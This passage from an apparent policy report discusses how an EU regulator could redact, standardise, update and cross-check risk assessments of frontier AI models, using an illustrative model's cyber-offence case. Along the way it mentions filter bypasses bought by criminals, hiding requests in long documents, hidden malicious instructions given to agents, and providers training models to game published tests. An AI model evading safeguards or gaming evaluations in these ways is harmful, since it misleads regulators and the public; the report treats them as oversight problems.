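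Suppose the provider claims that the effectiveness of its safeguards is a trade secret. The full version of part 8 reads: "Without safeguards, Model M adds about €104 million of harm a year. The safeguards remove about 70% of this (range: 40% to 85%), which leaves about €31 million (range: €7.5 million to €106 million)." For the redacted version, the provider proposes: "Without safeguards, Model M adds about €104 million of harm a year. The safeguards reduce this to below the threshold of €50 million."

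A reader can still work out that the safeguards would have to remove more than 52% of the harm, but can't see whether the evidence points to 53% or 95%, or that the assessors consider 40% possible. The new text also makes the AI Office's decision look odd, because it's unclear why the provider has to supply more evidence within eight weeks if the risk is simply below the threshold.

If the AI Office redacted the 70%, it would also have to delete the €31 million, because anyone who knows that the harm falls from €104 million to €31 million can calculate the percentage. It would have to delete the attack numbers on the first page too, since 26 attacks without safeguards and 8 with them give nearly the same result. Readers would then have to take the AI Office's word that the risk is acceptable.

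The better solution is to publish the percentages and remove the description of how the filters work. A competitor might use that description to copy the filters, but couldn't copy them from the 70% figure.

### When harmless details add up

Readers can combine several publications to work out details that no single one discloses. If the AI Office reports that Model M broke into 6 of 20 networks, then retires one network and reports 5 of the remaining 19, readers can tell that the model had broken into the retired one. After several such rounds, a provider could work out which kinds of network its model fails on and train it for them. Reporting result bands instead of exact scores makes this much harder, because both scores fall in the same band, 5 to 9.

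The pieces can also come from different organisations. The AI Office might report that two specialists needed less than a week to get past the filters. The provider might mention in its release notes that it changed how it handles long conversations, and one of the testers might give a talk on hiding requests in long documents. Someone who reads all three has a good idea of where to start trying to get past the filters, and finding them takes little effort with a language model.

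Before publication, the AI Office can test whether readers could reconstruct the redacted material, much as it measures uplift. Two specialists who haven't seen the full version get the redacted one, everything public about Model M and two days to work out what is missing. Another two try without the redacted version. If only the first pair succeeds, the redacted version probably reveals too much, although with so few people the difference could also come from skill. The AI Office should keep a list of everything it has published about each model and test, and repeat this comparison before it publishes anything else important.

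However, almost any detail could be part of some combination, so this argument could justify removing everything. Whoever makes it should have to name the other pieces of information, say where they are public and show what they reveal when combined with the detail.

### When secrecy hides poor work

The people who know enough to ask for a removal often have something to hide. A contractor may have built a faulty private test that outsiders can't check, a provider may have a weak filter, and the AI Office may have missed a deadline. So nobody should decide alone whether to remove evidence of their own mistake, and embarrassment should never be a reason for removal.

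An independent reviewer with access to the full version can check a random sample of the removals. If one removal in five is unjustified, a sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one unjustified removal (1 − 0.8^10). If one in twenty is unjustified, the chance falls to 40%. A sample will probably catch frequent misuse but can miss a single important case, so the reviewer should also check every removal that affects the conclusion.

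The reviewer must not reveal the removed material, but should otherwise be free to publish any criticism without approval from the AI Office or the provider. Anthropic's policy offers outside reviewers this freedom in its full review process. Under the Code, a provider's external evaluators also keep control over the publication of their findings, subject to existing confidentiality duties. The AI Office could apply the same rule to embedded evaluators, whose right to publish is an open question in its November 2026 call.

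The AI Office should also publish how many removals each party requested and how many the Office rejected. If it accepts every request from a provider, either the provider is unusually careful about what it asks to remove or nobody is checking the requests. If the reviewer and the AI Office disagree about a removal that affects the conclusion, the disagreement should appear on the first page, next to the conclusion.

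## Using the redacted version as a minimum standard for providers

Once the AI Office has published its redacted report on Model M, every other provider can read how it assessed the model for cyber offence. The AI Office could then require a provider's own analysis to contain at least as much. It would need to publish both the redacted procedure, which lists the steps, and a redacted specimen report, which shows how thoroughly a team has to carry them out. A provider that reads only "attack the safeguards" in the procedure might stop after an afternoon, but it can see from the specimen that two specialists spent days on that step.

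### From one report to a general requirement

The specimen describes one model, so officials have to turn its details into requirements that fit others. They can keep a passage only if the decision on Model M might have been different without it. They then remove whatever applies only to Model M and replace anything that only a regulator can do. For example, in the redacted report, Model M broke into 5 to 9 of the 20 networks in the AI Office's private test, with its safeguards off and access to a command line. Providers can't run that test, so the requirement becomes: "Test the model on whole simulated networks, with safeguards off and common hacking tools, and report successes and attempts."

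The redacted version contains enough information to serve as a minimum standard for providers. A provider can build its own networks from the published specification and use the published range for the number of criminal groups in its baseline.

Each of the Code's four risks needs its own example report, because a report on hospital attacks is little help in assessing loss of control. The examples should come from real assessments, preferably of superseded models. An invented example would avoid embarrassing anyone, but it wouldn't show that the AI Office can meet its own standard.

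### The checklist

This checklist is a proposal. An "equivalent" mark means the provider used another method and showed that it answers the same question at least as well.

| Item | Pass | Fail | Equivalent method shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scenarios | Every published scenario for the risk, plus one of the provider's own | A danger such as "cyber misuse" with no path to harm | A different breakdown that covers the same harms |
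| 2. Baseline | What attackers achieve without AI, with source and date | A comparison with other AI models only | The control group of an uplift study |
| 3. Thresholds | Set and dated before testing, each with a response | No date or no response | A limit for each barrier, where a yearly sum makes no sense |
| 4. Versions | The version on sale and the most capable one in internal use, safeguards on and off | "Latest version" | Tests of an earlier version, with evidence that the newer one is no more capable |
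| 5. Type of test | A test for each step where the model could matter most, built to the published specification | General benchmarks only | The provider's own design, compared with the published test on an older model |
| 6. Elicitation | The tools an attacker could get, at several computing budgets | Tools or budget not stated | Further training that brings out at least as much ability |
| 7. Results | Successes, attempts, 95% interval, human score, check for cheating | A bare percentage | Another recognised measure of uncertainty |
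| 8. Safeguards | Attacks by people whose skills and hours the report states; harmless requests blocked | Only the share of harmful requests blocked | A public reward for bypasses, with evidence of similar effort |
| 9. Estimate | A range with and without safeguards | "Moderate" | A safety case that an outsider has tried to refute |
| 10. Reasoning | How the evidence leads to the conclusion, and which results would have changed it | Text that would fit another model | None |
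| 11. Gaps and dissent | Each gap with its likely effect; signed objections, or how the team invited them | "No significant limitations" | None |

The last two items have no equivalent because no method can replace an explanation.

Model M's provider submitted its own analysis before the AI Office began its assessment. Its results against the checklist could look like this (illustrative):

| Item | What the provider's analysis contains | Mark |
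|---|---|---|
| 1. Scenarios | The hospital attack, and theft of a trusted customer's account | Pass |
| 2. Baseline | A comparison with the provider's previous model | Fail |
| 3. Thresholds | Dated before testing; the provider delays release if the model reaches one | Pass |
| 4. Versions | Version 1.3 with safeguards on and off; nothing on the newer version that staff use | Fail |
| 5. Type of test | 15 networks of its own design, compared with the published ones | Equivalent |
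| 6. Elicitation | No statement on whether the model had tools | Fail |
| 7. Results | 3 of 15 networks, interval 7% to 45%, professional testers 9; logs checked | Pass |
| 8. Safeguards | A red-team report with skills, hours and harmless requests blocked | Pass |
| 9. Estimate | A safety case, with an outside expert's attempt to refute it | Equivalent |
| 10. Reasoning | A full argument, but no result that would have changed the conclusion | Fail |
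| 11. Gaps and dissent | Four gaps with their likely effects; one engineer's signed objection | Pass |

The provider can correct the sixth item with one sentence if Model M had a command line in the tests. If it didn't, the provider has to repeat the tests with one. Until the provider answers, the AI Office should not treat the low score as evidence of low ability.

The provider receives a pass for safeguards even though the AI Office still wants better evidence that those safeguards stop criminals who can pay for a bypass. A pass means only that the analysis contains what a reader needs to judge it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting test results in a common format, warns of "safetywashing", where companies present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation. The AI Office should therefore publish the mark for each item and forbid providers from advertising the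 marks as a safety certificate.

### Deciding what is equivalent

A provider that claims to use an equivalent method should state which item the method replaces, what question that item is meant to answer, and why the method answers it at least as well. In the RAND working paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) name four qualities of a good evaluation that officials could use to judge such claims. The result should be valid within the test itself and informative about conditions outside it. Other teams should be able to reproduce the result and run the evaluation on their own equipment.

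For the fifth item, Model M's provider could test an older model, released before the AI Office published its example networks, on both those networks and its own. Suppose the older model breaks into 12 of the 20 published networks (60%) and 6 of the provider's 15 (40%). The provider's networks seem to be harder, so the capability threshold of 50% on the published networks corresponds to about 33% on the provider's, or 5 of 15. Model M broke into only 3, but the interval for its score extends to 45%, so the provider can't rule out that the model reaches the threshold. The conversion is rough because there are so few networks, but without it the provider could build a very hard test and present a low score as evidence of low risk.

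The AI Office should publish each equivalent it accepts or rejects and explain why, leaving out trade secrets. Other providers could then use an accepted method without having to justify it again, and could complain if the AI Office treated them differently.

### What legal force the standard could have

The AI Office could publish the checklist as guidance without changing any law. There is a recent precedent in the European Commission's October 2026 report on how providers should allocate responsibility for risk, which includes a detailed checklist. Guidance doesn't bind providers, but a provider that followed it would have a good argument in court, because under EU case law the Commission can't depart from its own published guidelines in a particular case without giving reasons.

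Guidance could also become evidence of what the law already requires. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". If several providers meet the checklist, another can hardly claim that nobody knows how to do it. This argument is strongest for the items about testing, because Article 55 doesn't mention the state of the art when it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A court may also want evidence from independent experts, since the regulator's use of a method doesn't by itself make it state of the art.

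A revised Code would carry more weight. Under the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. The think tank interface says the Code also shows how the Commission will probably interpret the AI Act. The Commission can also give a code "general validity" in the Union through an implementing act, but the AI Act doesn't explain what this would mean for a provider that refused to sign.

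Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets the standard is presumed to comply with the law, so an authority that disagrees has to prove its case, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Article 40 of the AI Act, *Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, extends this presumption to general-purpose models, but following the Code doesn't give providers the same presumption.

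The presumption of compliance is a reason not to turn the checklist into a harmonised standard too early. A provider that met all eleven items with weak tests would be presumed to comply, and the AI Office would have to show otherwise. If the checklist were guidance instead, the AI Office could still ask whether the tests were any good.

The Commission can write common specifications itself, and these create the same presumption of conformity, but only after it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have failed to deliver a satisfactory one in time. Article 41 lets a provider ignore a common specification if it justifies that its own solution is at least equivalent, so the third column of marks has a counterpart in the Act.

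Guidance should probably come first, followed by a revision of the Code once the AI Office has applied the checklist to several models. A harmonised standard should wait until the tests are more reliable.

### Providers outside the Code

In its guidelines, the European Commission suggests that providers outside the Code carry out a gap analysis, comparing their own measures with those in the Code. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. When it sets a fine, the Commission may count a signatory's commitments as a mitigating factor.

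The checklist would make the risk assessment part of the gap analysis easier. The provider could mark each item itself, attach the evidence, and explain every equivalent. For a "fail", it could state why the item doesn't apply or when it will supply what is missing. The AI Office should mark signatories and non-signatories by the same rules. Otherwise, a provider could avoid scrutiny by signing, or avoid the work by refusing to sign. Providers would need separate evidence for their cybersecurity and incident reporting duties, which the checklist doesn't cover.

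### Where the standards bodies stand

Formal standards won't fill this gap soon. In 2021, CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, set up JTC 21, a joint committee on AI. Its current work for the AI Act covers ten areas, including risk management, logging and human oversight, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as software that selects job applicants.

The first result is EN 18286, which specifies a quality management system for organisations that provide such systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission published its reference. A provider of general-purpose models could borrow its rules on documentation and responsibilities, but these don't include methods for testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to attack a hospital.

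Other standards are late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The cybersecurity draft only reached public enquiry in May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* page lists January 2027 as its publication date. In the amending regulation of July 2026, the European Union (2026) acknowledges that the delays made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Ombudsman has also examined a complaint about the transparency of the process and the variety of experts on the committee.

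Work on standards for general-purpose models hasn't properly begun. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex, in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, that the Commission wants to try out the Code first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. The Commission also can't adopt a common specification for now, because it has to request a standard first.

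European bodies can adopt standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and the European Commission prefers to build on them where they fit. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known ISO standard for AI, helps an organisation set up a management system. The Commission says it asked for EN 18286 because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match those of the AI Act. ISO's guidance on AI risk management and impact assessment is also general and prescribes no tests for the Code's four risks.

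### How far providers are from the minimum

A minimum standard has little effect if every provider already meets it, and it isn't credible if none can. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed assessment of providers' safety frameworks. It scores those of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it gives a score, quotations, the reasoning behind the score and a suggested improvement.

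Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The team also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

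No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it accepts, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. On this evidence, many providers would fail the checklist's items on thresholds and estimates, and some would fail its first item because they have no scenario of their own.

These scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less than it promises. The criteria reward making a commitment, and scoring them involves judgement. SaferAI, where the team worked, also promotes the kind of risk management it scored and has a contract on the Commission's CBRN lot. But anyone can check the published quotations. The scores date from December 2025, and companies have since revised their frameworks.

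Reed and colleagues' comparison with STREAM showed similar gaps in reports on individual models. Information also takes work to find because section names vary. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) counted 947 different section names in the documentation of AI models, with information about a model's use under 97 names and information about its evaluation under 52. The study proposes a common core of 20 to 30 fields. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) also finds that differences in sections, metrics and risk categories make it extremely difficult to compare companies' system cards, the documents that describe a model and its safety tests.

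An official can therefore expect two kinds of failure. A provider can correct a missing interval or a vague heading within days, but a missing baseline or an untested internal version takes weeks or months to fix. The AI Office could require providers to fix the first kind immediately and give them a year for the second. It could also compare each item with the best existing practice before making it compulsory. Even a company that combined all the best existing practices would reach only 54% in SaferAI's scoring, so every provider would fail a minimum based on all 65 criteria, and officials could not use it to decide whom to pursue first.

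### Objections to a common floor

Critics of minimum standards fear that providers will do no more than the minimum. A provider that now exceeds the checklist could save money by doing less, and could cite the AI Office's approval to justify it. SaferAI's figures suggest that most companies have more room to improve than to get worse, since the median company scores a third of what the best practices would achieve together. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, so the lack of a minimum hasn't protected high standards. But neither finding shows what companies do after a regulator introduces one. The AI Office could reduce the risk by adding a practice to the checklist once half of the providers follow it, although a provider that wants to keep the minimum low would then have a reason not to adopt new practices first.

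Providers may also train their models to do well on the published tests. Audits of the two SWE-bench tests found strong evidence that models memorise public tasks. The checklist reveals the type of test and its specification but not the private tasks, which should make memorisation harder, though nobody has shown by how much. Training on similar networks doesn't invalidate a test of hacking ability, because a model that learns to break into them has become more dangerous and should get a high score. The problem is worse for tests of behaviour, because a provider could train a model to refuse requests that resemble the specimen without making it refuse others. The AI Office could detect this only with private tests that look different.

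A more basic objection is that the science is too young to fix a standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes a significant shortage of good, widely adopted assessments and says that best practices are still evolving. Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards could hold back better methods, and propose a permanent group of independent researchers to keep the standards current. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, replies that a common reporting format is compatible with different methods. This is convincing for items such as the version, the tools and the number of attempts, which a reader needs for any test, but less so for the type of test, where the checklist favours one method. These are arguments rather than findings. *Evaluation Cards* also points out that a common format can itself crowd out other ways of documenting evidence. Each item about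 methods should therefore expire after a year unless the AI Office renews it.

The cost for small companies is easier to assess, because the rules apply to few of them. Under the indicative criterion in the Commission's guidelines, a firm that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that means about 3.3 × 10^24. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs €2 an hour, that much compute would cost about €4.6 million. If the checklist took 12 person-months at €10,000 each, it would add €120,000, or less than 3%. The chip speed, rental price, staff time and salary figures are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. The AI Office could also let such a firm rely on the original provider's analysis for anything the change doesn't affect.

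Finally, providers that copy the regulator's scenarios will also miss the dangers it missed. Suppose each of five providers has a 30% chance of overlooking a certain danger. If they work independently, all five overlook it about once in 400 cases (0.3^5). If they all use the AI Office's list, and the AI Office is as likely to overlook the danger as they are, the chance is 30%. In practice, their analyses are never fully independent, because their staff read the same papers. SaferAI's finding that most companies hardly look for unknown risks also suggests that they already overlook some of the same dangers. The first item partly addresses this by requiring each provider to include a scenario of its own. Ten providers would give the AI Office ten such scenarios to consider for its list, but no one has tested whether companies would suggest anything that makes their own models look worse.

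### Duties in California, New York and Illinois

California and New York have taken a different approach. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large providers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has largely the same text. But Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that neither law sets a minimum standard for the framework.

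Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million under SB 53 for each violation of its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to promise little. A provider that commits to testing every new version with its safeguards off can break that commitment, while a provider that commits to testing "as appropriate" can hardly break its own. A minimum standard removes part of the advantage of vague commitments, because a provider that makes one would fail that item of the standard.

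The state laws are more explicit than the EU rules about models that only a company's own staff use. They require providers to describe how they manage the risks from internal use and to report on them every three months or on another reasonable schedule. It is unclear whether the AI Act covers internal use, although several parts of the Code address it. The checklist's fourth item would bring the EU closer to American practice.

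Illinois's SB 315 adds a provision for audits from 2028. Auditors will need a standard other than the company's own plan, because otherwise a company with a weak plan could pass every year by following it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that standardised external audits of companies' safety frameworks don't yet exist. Auditors in Illinois could use the relevant parts of a published European checklist, even though it would have no legal force there.

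### One report for several authorities

A provider that sells Model M in Europe and the United States would prefer to write one report. Delaney and colleagues show how this could work for internal use, with a guide meant to satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code at once. The guide covers two dangers: a model that acts harmfully on its own, and an employee who misuses or steals it. For each, the provider reports on means, motive and opportunity, for example what the model can do, whether it has misbehaved in tests, and which systems it can reach. The provider puts details of its defences against employees in a confidential annex for regulators, because those details could help someone steal the model.

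Christoph makes a similar argument about tests before release. He proposes that every Model Report include a standard summary covering the model version, the evaluators' access, the elicitation, the statistics and the types of hazard. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the tests meet its own requirements without repeating them. He argues that if every authority designs its own form, a provider may have to prepare five different packages.

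A provider can reuse the evidence from its European assessment in California more easily than the conclusion. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Model M's ordinary hospital attack costs €4 million, so it would normally fall outside that definition, although ten such attacks a year are central to the European assessment. The rare attack that shuts down hospitals across the Union could matter under both. Harmful manipulation, which every signatory of the Code must assess, isn't among the dangers listed in California's definition.

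Deadlines differ too. California requires providers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Code sets a limit of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. A provider could meet both by using the shorter deadline in each case, but updating a report every six months for the AI Office would not be frequent enough for a three-month schedule in California.

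The practical solution is one evidence file shared by all authorities, to which each would add its own scenarios, thresholds and decision. The shared file would cover versions, test conditions, results, safeguards and gaps, and could follow parts 2, 5, 6, 7 and 11 of the reporting template. The provider would also need to record which authority may see which annex, because a document that is confidential in Brussels may fall under different disclosure rules in Sacramento.

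A mistake in the shared file would mislead every authority at once, so the authorities should divide the checking between them. If the AI Office reran the network test and an American authority examined the safeguards, each could learn from the other's result, and both would have better evidence than if they had read the same report separately.

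## Updating assessments and checking the process itself

The AI Office's decision on Model M depends on tests of version 1.3. Next month the provider may change the model, criminals may find better tools for it, or someone may discover that the assessors made a mistake. The AI Office therefore has to keep each assessment current and check from time to time whether its process produces consistent and correct results.

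### When to reopen an assessment

To reopen an assessment, the assessors need a reason to doubt a particular input, and that input determines how much work they have to repeat. The table is a proposal, and its examples are illustrative.

| Trigger | Example for Model M | What the assessors repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New version | Version 1.4, after further training | The standard test series |
| New tools | The provider connects the model to a network scanner | Runs with that tool; the estimates for finding a flaw and getting in |
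| Better elicitation | Someone publishes a harness that doubles scores on the public networks | The series with the best available set-up |
| Changed safeguards | The provider loosens a filter that blocked too many harmless requests | The safeguard tests |
| Incident or near miss | Criminals use the model against a hospital | The step of the risk model that the incident contradicts |
| Set interval | Six months without any of the above | A check of every input's date, and a short test series |

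The assessors should compare each new version with the last one they assessed in full. If four small updates each let Model M break into one more network, its score rises from 6 to 10 and reaches the capability threshold, even though no single update looked important.

Someone also has to watch for these events. In a statement published with the *Code of Practice*, the chairs of its safety chapter warned that constant deadlines at the AI Office left nobody with the job of following the frontier of AI development, and they recommended a foresight unit. Until that unit exists, the people named in part 12 of the reporting template should check for their triggers on a fixed day each month.

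### What providers must update

Under the Code, signatories must update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. Most of the Code's examples match the triggers above, but two go further: a marked improvement in test methods, and a serious incident or near miss involving another provider's model with similar abilities. So if criminals use a competitor's model to attack a hospital, Model M's provider may have to revise its own report. It can do this only if it hears about the attack, which is a good reason for the AI Office to send the other providers a short account without the sensitive details.

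If the provider changes the model, it must finish the new risk assessment and the update before it releases the change. In all other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time". The provider must then send the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally. A provider with slow approvals can therefore take months without missing a fixed deadline. The AI Office should ask when the provider discovered the problem as well as when it approved the update.

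Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model, or if they will release a more capable model in less than a month. Releases are often delayed, so an official should record the promised release date and request the update if the provider misses it.

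Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at points set in advance, such as when training compute reaches a certain amount or more users get access. They must also monitor models on the market. According to CADE, the AI Office discussed at the July 2026 taskforce meeting how data on real-world use could complement pre-release tests. Providers decide for themselves what to look for in this data, so evidence from outsiders also matters. The Code gives independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, with some exceptions for safer models. Providers can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

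### The serious-incident template

Providers can use the Commission's November 2025 template to show that they comply with the Article 55 duty to report serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert. Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, and the draft guidance on that duty (European Commission, 2025) doesn't cover general-purpose models.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists nine items that a provider must report. Each can change a different part of Model M's risk model:

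| What the provider reports | What it can change |
|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | Attempts a year; how long attackers stay unnoticed |
| 2. Harm and victims | Harm per success |
| 3. Chain of events | The steps themselves, if the attackers took another route |
| 4. Model involved | Which version's estimate needs revision |
| 5. Evidence of the model's involvement | Whether the attack counts as added harm or belongs to the baseline |
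| 6. The provider's response | The estimate for safeguards from now on |
| 7. What the provider recommends to authorities | The AI Office's own response |
| 8. Root cause, including failed safeguards | The share of groups that get past the safeguards |
| 9. Related patterns, such as data on near misses | The same share, and attempts a year |

The first seven items are due in an initial report. The provider has two days to submit it if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The period begins when the provider learns of its model's involvement or has good reason to suspect it, which may be long after the attack. Until the incident is resolved, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks.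 The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution.

The last two items are the most useful for estimating how well safeguards work, but they can arrive months after the rest. The AI Office should ask for preliminary answers to both as soon as it has the initial report. Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own, so the AI Office may first hear of them in an updated Model Report or when a serious incident follows.

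The template may also lack a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, judging by act legal's remark that one would expect it to have one. Without that field, officials could count the same incident twice. According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), the template comes as a PDF and a Word file, so staff will probably have to copy the answers into a database before they can look for patterns.

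### Changing the risk model after an incident

Suppose that five weeks into the provider's eight-week deadline, criminals use Model M to help encrypt a hospital's files, causing €9 million in damage (all figures are illustrative). They bought a way around the filters and entered the hospital's systems with a stolen password.

The assessors should include the €9 million attack in their average instead of replacing the average with it. If the current average harm of €4 million comes from 30 earlier attacks, the new one raises it to about €4.2 million. The stolen password matters more, because the risk model leaves out that route. The assessors have to add it to both the baseline and the estimate with Model M, because criminals also stole passwords before AI.

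The largest change is to the estimate for the safeguards. The assessors had estimated that 30% of groups get unrestricted access, and they give this estimate about as much weight as observing 10 groups, 3 of which got through. Adding the new case raises the estimate to 4 of 11, or 36%, and the residual risk from €31 million to €38 million, which is still below the €50 million threshold.

The provider then searches its logs and finds 25 groups, including this one, that tried to use Model M for similar attacks. Sixteen of them got past the filters. The combined figure is 19 of 35, or 54%, and the residual risk rises to €56 million. The AI Office now requires mitigation without waiting for the remaining three weeks.

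The 25 groups found in the logs aren't a random sample. They exclude any group that got past the filters unnoticed, which makes the true share higher, but a search that starts from suspicious accounts may find too many successful groups. The record should state both possibilities, along with the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change. If the assessors decide that an incident changes nothing, they should write down why, so that readers can tell they considered the incident rather than just filing the report.

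### Two teams assess the same model

To check the whole process, the AI Office can have two teams assess the same model from scoping to decision without contact between them. Under the workloads assumed earlier, the second team adds four person-months to a standard assessment, so the AI Office may have enough staff time for only one such trial a year.

It is much cheaper to give both teams the same case files, with the test results but without the conclusions. Such a trial leaves out differences in how teams run tests and shows only whether they judge the evidence alike. Here are illustrative results for 40 files:

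| | Team B accepts | Team B doesn't accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A accepts | 24 | 5 | 29 |
| Team A doesn't accept | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Total | 27 | 13 | 40 |

The teams agree on 32 of 40 files, or 80%. But two teams that both accept most models would often agree even if they decided at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

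Team A accepts 72.5% of the files and Team B 67.5%. By chance, both would accept 0.725 × 0.675, or 48.9%, and both would decline 0.275 × 0.325, or 8.9%. Chance agreement is therefore 57.9%, and κ is (0.80 − 0.579) ÷ (1 − 0.579), or about 0.53. The teams achieve roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance. With only 40 files, the 95% interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.82.

Kappa can mislead when nearly all the cases are easy. If both teams accepted 36 files and each accepted two that the other declined, they would agree on 90% of the files, but kappa would be slightly below zero. The organisers would learn almost nothing from such a trial about how the teams handle difficult models, so they should include enough files near the threshold.

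For each of the eight disputed files, the organisers should find the first input on which the teams differed. If six of the disputes began with the estimate for safeguards, the procedure needs a clearer rule for making that estimate. The organisers should also compare the teams' inputs for the files on which they agreed, because two errors can cancel out.

Two teams can agree and both be wrong, since they may share the same mistaken assumption. A few files should therefore cover older models whose misuse is now well documented, so that the teams' assessments can be checked against what happened.

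### What the joint testing exercises found

The international network of AI institutes has run three joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a proof of concept on one model in November 2024, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

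The third exercise tested agents, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. The models are now old, but the exercise was mainly about test methods. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two models acted as agents with simulated tools. Two other models and human annotators then judged whether each agent had behaved safely.

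The human annotators found safe behaviour in about 46% of tasks for the larger agent and 23% for the smaller one, averaged across languages. The judging models disagreed with the humans on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. In one task, the judges classified a request to move money from stolen accounts as harmless. In others, an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, which humans counted as a failure but some judges did not. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but in Mandarin Chinese they were stricter.

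Human annotators also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some gave a verdict in every doubtful case, while others marked such cases as impossible to judge. Seah and colleagues recommend settling ambiguous tasks before the test, much as the workshop on Model M set its thresholds in advance.

Language made some results look safer than they were. When the task was harmless, the agents resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team found that the agents often just failed to carry out the instructions, and expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. Translators had also sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, which then failed. Only two of the nine languages, English and French, are among the EU's 24 official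 languages, so the AI Office knows little about how its own graders would do in Polish or Greek.

The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) describes the other part, which covered hacking and was run by the AI Office and two other members. The three started from a common set-up with two open models, 119 puzzles from two benchmarks and ten attempts per puzzle, then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected success most, while changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect. Doubling the computing budget added almost no successes, and going beyond five attempts per puzzle hardly reduced the uncertainty.

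Faulty test environments also affected the results. On one benchmark, a keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. If an institute had compared the two models' raw scores, part of the difference could have come from the test environments.

The institutes divided the settings among themselves, so the exercise shows more about settings than about whether two institutes would reach the same conclusion about the same model. AISI and its American counterpart have since published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of the model Kimi K3. A test of consistency would require them to write separate conclusions before comparing them.

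### Scoring past forecasts

For the AI Office to check some of an assessment's predictions, the assessors need to write down events with a date and a probability, such as a 20% chance that a working bypass for Model M appears in public within six months. The Office can then grade these forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

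Suppose an assessor gave ten different events a 20% chance each, and four of them happened. Her score is (4 × 0.8² + 6 × 0.2²) ÷ 10, or 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have got by always answering 50%. This could still be bad luck, because if 20% had been right every time and the events were independent, four or more would have happened in about 12% of such sets. The AI Office should therefore wait for several dozen forecasts before it gives an expert's estimates less weight.

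The AI Office's actions also affect the outcome. If the assessors predict more hospital attacks and the provider then tightens its safeguards, a year without an increase doesn't prove the assessors wrong. They should make a separate forecast for each possible response and score only the forecast for the response that occurred. The same method should apply to providers' forecasts of when they will reach a higher risk tier.

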